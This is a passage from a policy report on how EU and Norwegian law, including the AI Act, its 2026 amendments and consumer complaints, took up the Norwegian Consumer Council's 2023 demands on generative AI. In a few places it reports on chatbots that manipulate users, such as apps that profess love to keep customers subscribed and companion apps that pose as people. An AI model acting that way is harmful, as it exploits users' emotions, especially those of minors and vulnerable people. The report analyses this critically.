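| Disclose AI-made content | Article 50(2) and (4): machine-readable marks, plus disclosure of deepfakes and some text on public matters | Partly met | Deepfake disclosure, yes; machine-readable marks, no |
| Ban manipulative techniques | Article 5(1)(a) and (b), only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Partly met | Yes, Commission; Parliament widened it |
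| Limit first-person language, emojis and simulated emotion | No such rule | Refused | No |
| Publish model documentation | Article 53: public summary of training content; technical file for authorities on request | Partly met | Yes, Parliament, with a narrower public summary |
| Publish energy, water and carbon data | Article 53 and Annex XI: energy use in the non-public technical file | Partly met | Energy measurement, yes, Parliament |
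| Register all baseline models publicly | Article 52(6): public list of models with systemic risk only | Partly met | Yes, Parliament, for all foundation models |
| Require an authority's approval for some generative AI | No such rule | Refused | No |
| Right to complain to an authority | Article 85 | Met | Yes, Parliament |
| Right to an explanation | Article 86, for significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | Partly met | Yes, Parliament |
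| Collective redress | Article 110 | Met | Yes, Parliament |

The three demands that the Act fully met were all in drafts that predated the report, so the report cannot have introduced them. It may have helped to keep them in the Act, since the Parliament could have traded them away. But BEUC was defending the same rights article by article, and its letters are a more likely reason they survived than a general report that reached the negotiators through BEUC.

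Two provisions moved toward Forbrukerrådet's position after the report was published. The Parliament had asked only for a summary of copyrighted training data, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the final text requires a public summary of the training content as a whole. The negotiators also added a duty to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. These are the changes the report is most likely to have influenced, but the case for its influence is weak, because copyright holders were also pressing for openness about training data, and governments and AI companies were all discussing watermarks in 2023.

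The final text, however, dropped the Parliament's proposal to put every foundation model on a public register. It also dropped the right to take an authority that fails to act to court. Providers of many free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation. Other providers must give theirs to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, on request (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*). The documentation includes information on energy consumption (*Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur), but consumers comparing chatbots will not see it.

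The Act did not include Forbrukerrådet's most distinctive demand, limits on chatbots that imitate people. Its ban on manipulation could cover an extreme case, but an authority would have to show that the system materially distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. An app that merely professes love to keep a customer subscribed would probably fall outside the ban. Otherwise the Act relies on telling people that they are talking to a machine, which Forbrukerrådet had considered insufficient.

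The Danish minister's view that existing or upcoming law covered most of the recommendations was therefore fair for complaints and group lawsuits, which were among the principles put to her. It was less accurate for explanations, because most consumer chatbots are not high-risk systems.

### How consumer groups and scholars judged the deal

In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (9 December 2023), BEUC called the result of the negotiations "underwhelming". It welcomed the ban on social scoring, the extra requirements for AI in insurance, and the rights to complain and to seek collective redress. It objected that the law left virtual assistants and toys with AI "basically unregulated", did not require independent audits of the models behind ChatGPT, and relied too much on companies regulating themselves. Pachl wanted authorities to use product safety law, the GDPR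 and consumer law as an additional safety net. The statement does not mention *Ghost in the machine*.

BEUC was judging a political agreement before the final text existed, and one or two of its criticisms now look too strong. BEUC complained that emotion recognition would remain legal. The adopted Act bans it at work and in schools, with exceptions, and lists most other uses as high-risk, which was the minimum BEUC had asked for in October. However, the Act's definition of emotion recognition only covers systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover a chatbot that guesses a user's mood from typed messages. An AI safety component in a toy can also count as high-risk. BEUC was right about audits. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but providers do not have to undergo regular outside audits.

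The Parliament presented the same deal more favourably. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed consumers' right to complain and receive "meaningful explanations" among the main results, along with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) took a position close to BEUC's, that some protections had been won but the Act fell short of its potential.

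In *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, legal scholar Ebers asks whether the Act does enough for consumers and whether it and consumer law are "two worlds apart". He analyses the Act's bans, its rules for generative, high-risk and low-risk systems, and its enforcement. The low-risk category matters particularly to consumers because most of the products they use fall into it. Ebers does not examine which groups shaped the Act, so his chapter is no evidence for or against the campaign's influence.

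Politics remains the best explanation for the dispute over models. EPIC, the American group that had co-signed the letter to President Biden, reported in *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) that the last month of talks stalled on two major issues: foundation models, and the exceptions for law enforcement and national security. On foundation models, the Parliament held out against three large governments. It had its own position to defend and a large majority behind it, which is enough to explain why binding rules survived.

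### Liability after the AI Liability Directive

Forbrukerrådet also wanted clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, but Forbrukerrådet thought it was too weak because consumers would have to prove that the company was at fault, for example by showing that it had breached the AI Act. Few people have the technical and legal knowledge to do that. Forbrukerrådet asked for liability without fault and a reversed burden of proof.

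It got neither from this directive, which the Commission withdrew in October 2025 after announcing in February that it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was a real but limited loss for consumers, because the draft would have been hard to use.

A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. The Commission had proposed it before the Norwegian report appeared. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It does not treat information itself as a product, so someone who acts on a chatbot's false answer may still have no claim.

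### The Act in late 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans on manipulation and social scoring have applied since February 2025, and the duties for providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes took effect on 2 August 2026, as Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported. Forbrukerrådet had asked authorities more than three years earlier not to wait for the new law.

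Other parts of the Act will apply later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act and reduce the burden on companies. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It entered into force on 27 July as the first formal amendment of the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

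The omnibus postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as employment and education, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and lifts to 2 August 2028. It also delayed the requirement to mark synthetic content until 2 December 2026 (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). Consumers' right to know that a high-risk system is being used on them now also has a grace period (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026). The right to an explanation probably has little practical use before December 2027, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

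The omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse (AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). The ban on "nudification" followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Lawmakers were evidently willing to ban a kind of generative AI outright once its harm was visible and hard to dispute. The harm from emotional dependence on a chatbot is usually less visible and easier to dispute.

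Enforcement is at an early stage. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that civil society groups are urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

The Act does not apply in Norway. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to three non-members, but new EU laws apply there only after they are added to the EEA Agreement. The AI Act has not been added, and according to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation, it needs the Norwegian parliament's consent. The government had planned a Norwegian AI law for late summer 2026 and now aims to present a bill in spring 2027, if talks with the EU allow. The government opened a consultation on the omnibus changes on 30 October (Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*).

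According to Digi.no, Karianne Tung, then minister for digitalisation, said in August that the delay did not leave AI unregulated because technology-neutral laws on privacy, crime and copyright still applied. Forbrukerrådet had made the same argument in 2023 about the years before the AI Act. Norwegian companies must already follow the Act for systems intended for use in the EU, but consumers in Norway cannot yet use its right to complain.

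## Later consumer action on AI chatbots, 2024 to 2026

In *Ghost in the machine* (2023), Forbrukerrådet asked for consumers to have the right to deal with a person instead of a chatbot. The AI Act does not give them that right, and Forbrukerrådet asked for it again on 30 November 2026 in a report on customer service called *Jeg vil snakke med et menneske* ("I want to speak to a human"). None of Forbrukerrådet's other work since 2023 takes up a demand from *Ghost in the machine* so directly.

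### The right to reach a human

Forbrukerrådet based the report on a spring 2026 survey of 2,040 Norwegians and a spot check of companies, according to kode24's *Bare 4 prosent vil snakke med chatbot på kundeservice* (2026). Only 4 percent of consumers said they wanted to use a chatbot or AI chat when they needed help, and the telephone was still the favourite. Yet 57 percent of the companies offered a chatbot, according to Forbrukerrådet's announcement of the report, *Forbrukerrådet vil lovfeste retten til å snakke med et menneske* (Kaldestad, 2026).

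The other figures concern how hard it is to get help. Nearly one in four people had trouble finding contact details for customer service, and 52 percent thought it was often difficult to get help when something went wrong. Of those who met obstacles, 22 percent dropped the matter. Norwegians spend an average of 4.6 hours on a complaint.

Mette Fossum, Forbrukerrådet's director, concluded that consumers do not want to talk to a chatbot. The survey supports a narrower claim, that few people would pick one first. It measures what people tell an interviewer they want, and a question about preferred channels leaves out waiting times and prices. Someone who prefers the phone might still choose a chatbot to avoid half an hour in a queue or a higher price for the service. Respondents may also have had different products in mind. Older customer-service bots follow a script, while newer ones run on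 language models. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reports that a Dublin lecturer stressed this difference to the Irish radio station Newstalk. People who dislike scripted bots may not dislike the newer ones.

The figures on abandoned complaints are better evidence for a new right because they describe what people did. But they are not specific to chatbots, since a hidden phone number or a long queue can also make a customer give up. The 57 percent figure counts companies that offer a chatbot, whether or not customers can get past it.

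Forbrukerrådet's case doesn't really depend on chatbots being unpopular, because even if most customers liked them, some would have a problem that the chatbot could not solve. Fossum argued that Norwegians have enough rights on paper but must spend too much effort to use them, so poor customer service moves costs from the company to the customer. Forbrukerrådet therefore wants a statutory right to reach a human, contact details that are easy to find, rules that keep AI and chatbots from becoming obstacles, and stronger incentives for companies to settle justified claims themselves.

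The first of these is nearly the same as the 2023 demand for a human alternative at no extra cost. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Digital products and services are getting worse* (February 2026) opens with the question "May I speak to a human?" and describes a customer with a broken smart speaker who has to argue with a chatbot. In 2023 the demand was part of a programme for regulating generative AI, but by late 2026 it belonged to a campaign about complaints and customer service, which the council would have had reason to run anyway.

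The response from business has been friendly but selective. Two companies joined the launch webinar, the power supplier Gudbrandsdal Energi and the electronics chain Elkjøp. The programme in Struksnæs (2026), *La meg snakke med et menneske! Webinar om framtidens kundeservice 30. november*, included the question of whether consumers should have a right to talk to a person. Marius Røed Sveipe, who runs Gudbrandsdal Energi, said that his company adopted a chatbot early but was also among those that dropped it, and that a person can solve many problems faster. Forbrukerrådet had picked the company as a good example, so its experience is weak evidence of what the right would cost a retailer with millions of customers. The news agency story that kode24 published on launch day included no response from the government or a business association.

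In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch consumer and markets authority said that organisations using chatbots should always let people speak to an employee. They said companies should also tell customers when they are talking to a machine and ensure that it does not give incorrect or evasive answers. The two authorities relied partly on existing consumer law and promised to give the subject extra attention, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that the data protection authority also saw a need to look at stricter rules. These positions are close to what the 2023 campaign wanted from regulators, but they came more than two years later and deal with customer service rather than with the companies that build the models.

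The law firm blog Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* gives a more cautious account of the law. According to the series, a chatbot cannot be a company's only contact channel, but EU consumers have no right across all sectors to demand a human. The two positions are compatible because a company can be required to offer another channel without every customer being entitled to deal with a person in every dispute. Forbrukerrådet's proposal would create that right in Norway.

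The right seems to exist already in financial services. Wilson reported in July 2026 that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing EU rules that let people ask for human help instead of a chatbot. The article refers to shoppers in general, but the department's involvement suggests that the rules come from a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance. The Commission proposed that directive in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so *Ghost in the machine* cannot have prompted it.

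### The complaints about Meta's AI training

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had told users that it would train AI models on their posts and pictures unless they objected by 26 June 2024. On 6 June, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Legal complaint against Metas use of personal content for AI training* (2024) announced a formal complaint to Datatilsynet, a stronger step than the letters of 2023. The privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, wrote the complaint and filed others like it across Europe.

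The main dispute is about consent. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without asking if its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. Meta relied on legitimate interest and offered an opt-out. Forbrukerrådet argued that this was not a valid basis, and that Meta had deliberately made the opt-out cumbersome through vague wording and deceptive design. It called the matter urgent because nobody can remove personal data from a model once training has begun. Forbrukerrådet pointed out in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet* that some of the material was more than 15 years old, and people had posted it with no thought of AI.

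This continues the 2023 demand that authorities enforce existing law immediately and applies the legal argument of *Ghost in the machine* to a specific company. Like the 2020 Grindr complaint, it gave an authority a definite question to decide.

Eight days later Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead regulator under the one-stop shop, welcomed Meta's decision to pause. The timing suggests that the complaints added pressure, but the DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) does not mention them. According to the statement, Meta told the DPC about its plans in March 2024, and the DPC identified problems and raised them with the company. A regulator has some reason to credit its own work, and the complaints may have made the DPC firmer. But it was in talks with Meta before Forbrukerrådet acted, so Meta might well have paused without the complaints. Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland,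 Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model* also credits the DPC, with support from the data protection commissioner in Hamburg.

Datatilsynet had said that it had the tools to stop Meta if the practice was illegal, but by 2 September 2024 it had forwarded the Norwegian complaint to Ireland, where the Italian case against OpenAI also went. The DPC produced a preliminary draft decision in May 2025, and noyb responded on 28 May. That response is the last entry in noyb's case log, *C081-01 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, which lists the case as pending.

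Meta resumed its plan on 27 May 2025. During the pause, the European data protection authorities had issued a general opinion on AI models. On the DPC's recommendation, Meta had also given users more notice and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps, filtered its data sets, and updated its risk assessments. The easier form at least partly addresses one of Forbrukerrådet's two main objections. Meta did not address the other, and still trains on people's public posts without asking for consent.

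Forbrukerrådet wrote to Meta five days before the training began (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2025). The letter repeats the argument on legitimate interest and adds several others. Meta had not published its full assessment weighing its own interests against its users'. It had set a deadline for objections, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. People without an account could not object, even if they appeared in someone else's pictures, which is a particular problem for children. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet voiced the same concern about other people's photos in Digi.no's *Datatilsynet bekymret over Meta-trening av KI-modeller i Europa*.

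The letter also covers the chatbot that Meta had built into WhatsApp. Meta called it optional, but users could hardly remove it. In one notice, Meta told users that it would not use their conversations with the chatbot for training, but the linked terms said that it could. Forbrukerrådet thought this might be misleading under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. This is a strong point because consumer authorities can act on misleading information without waiting for the Irish regulator. Forbrukerrådet reserved the right to go to court or to the authorities.

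Other organisations went to court and lost. On 12 May 2025, the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training started. The case also involved the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application by a Dutch foundation because it lacked urgency, without ruling on whether the training was lawful.

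The Cologne judgment carries more weight, but it is an interim ruling after a brief examination. The losing side could not appeal to Germany's federal court, and the consumer group could decide whether to start full proceedings, according to PwC's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA*. The legal scholar Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, sharply criticizes the judges, saying they relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing and that cites no provision of the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection commissioner expressed serious concerns at the hearing and announced urgent action against Meta, but dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a common European position. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two attendees, one of them on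 the consumer group's side. Her point about the press release is easier to check, and it is serious because the court gave great weight to a release that did not decide the complaints.

### Companion apps and advertising

*Ghost in the machine* was most distinctive in its treatment of chatbots that imitate affection, which the AI Act largely did not address. BEUC returned to them in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced with a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po. The clinic tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI by using the apps itself. Replika and My AI had also been Forbrukerrådet's main examples in 2023, but its evidence came from press reports.

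The study attributes the risk to a combination of features: the app remembers earlier conversations, mirrors the user's feelings, presents itself as a person and is always available. Together these create something like a relationship, which the study describes as most dangerous for minors and other vulnerable people. It also identifies gaps in EU law. Tests like these can show how an app behaves but not how many users come to harm, and a regulator who wanted to restrict a design feature would need evidence of both. The project shows that BEUC still held to the 2023 concern after losing on the issue in the AI Act.

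In Sweden, the consumer association Sveriges Konsumenter took up hidden commercial influence, which Forbrukerrådet had wanted companies to disclose. OpenAI had gradually been introducing ads tailored to users' conversations in ChatGPT, and many expected them to reach Sweden next after the company announced an office there. Fanari's *Riktad reklam i AI-chattbottar* (2026), which the association published in June, found that 37 percent of Swedish consumers believe covert advertising already occurs. The report is a shortened undergraduate thesis about attitudes, so it is evidence of distrust rather than of covert advertising.

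BEUC also kept working on the AI Act, warning on 7 May 2026 that the omnibus amendments risked creating "dangerous regulatory loopholes", but the amendments became law that summer. Two weeks after the warning, consumer groups filed complaints against Meta, TikTok and Google about financial scams on their platforms, not the companies' chatbots.

### The Digital Fairness Act and technical standards

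BEUC's largest current opportunity is the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that keeps its substance and applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A companion proposal would replace the rules governing the CPC network, which BEUC asked to look into chatbots in April 2023. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so any new duty is probably years away. The act would also have to enter the EEA Agreement before it could apply in Norway.

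BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) called the planned law the key tool for updating consumer protection. It put consumers' losses from unfair online practices at €7.9 billion a year, a figure that covers practices such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation rather than chatbots in particular. The Commission's 2024 review of consumer law had found much the same problems and, as Inside Privacy noted, had also drawn attention to the lack of a right to human contact. The proposal therefore has much broader origins than the campaign on generative AI.

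The Digital Fairness Act could still matter a great deal for chatbots. Lawmakers are rewriting the directive, so they could close the gap that Forbrukerrådet found in 2023 and have the law explicitly protect a consumer's decision to keep using a service. Depending on the final wording, rules on addictive design might also cover companion apps that profit from users' attachment. In the first academic assessment, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the ideas but doubt whether the text is coherent enough to protect people effectively. They leave open how well it would deal with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

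Forbrukerrådet staff also gave presentations on generative AI as part of technical standardisation work in May 2024 and May 2025. Standards matter because the AI Act presumes that a provider of a high-risk system complies with the law if it follows the official standards. Much of the law's practical content therefore depends on committees in which companies usually have more experts than consumer groups do. The presentations show that Forbrukerrådet took part, but showing influence would require a draft standard that later changed in the direction it wanted.

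### The terms of six AI services

Researchers outside the campaign have examined whether the contracts for AI services treat consumers fairly. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people used each service's terms to answer 59 questions about it, and resolved any disagreements with a colleague experienced in legal texts.

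All six companies reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none promised any level of quality, even to paying customers. All six also made users solely responsible for what the chatbot produces, and users could lose their accounts if they failed to meet this responsibility. Pandit and colleagues argue that consumers cannot meet it. The company chooses the training data, builds the model and adds hidden instructions to whatever the user types, while the user can only rephrase the question. Forbrukerrådet had asked in 2023 for rules on which company in the supply chain is responsible for harm, but these contracts assign that responsibility to none of them.

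The terms of every service except Gemini let the company train on users' conversations unless they opted out. Google covers training in its privacy policy, which the study left out because Gemini's terms did not link to it. Anthropic's terms let it train on a conversation even after an opt-out if the user had rated an answer. Only Microsoft's terms for Copilot provided for advertising based on conversations, but OpenAI moved into advertising in 2026, so this finding may already be out of date.

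The contracts differed more on the recourse they gave dissatisfied customers. Five companies accepted that the consumer's local law applies, but DeepSeek recognised only Chinese law. Four offered some human involvement when they suspend or close an account. The other two gave no assurance that a person would look at the case, which is a smaller version of the problem in Forbrukerrådet's customer-service report.

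Pandit and colleagues call the terms "potentially unfair" and leave the verdict to authorities and courts, because a harsh clause does not prove that a company enforces it, and EU law may make some of these clauses void. A consumer who reads such a clause cannot easily tell that it might be void, and may give up a valid claim because of it. The researchers recommend that consumer protection authorities investigate whether people can fulfil the responsibilities that these contracts give them. In June 2023, European consumer groups had asked the same authorities to start investigating generative AI.
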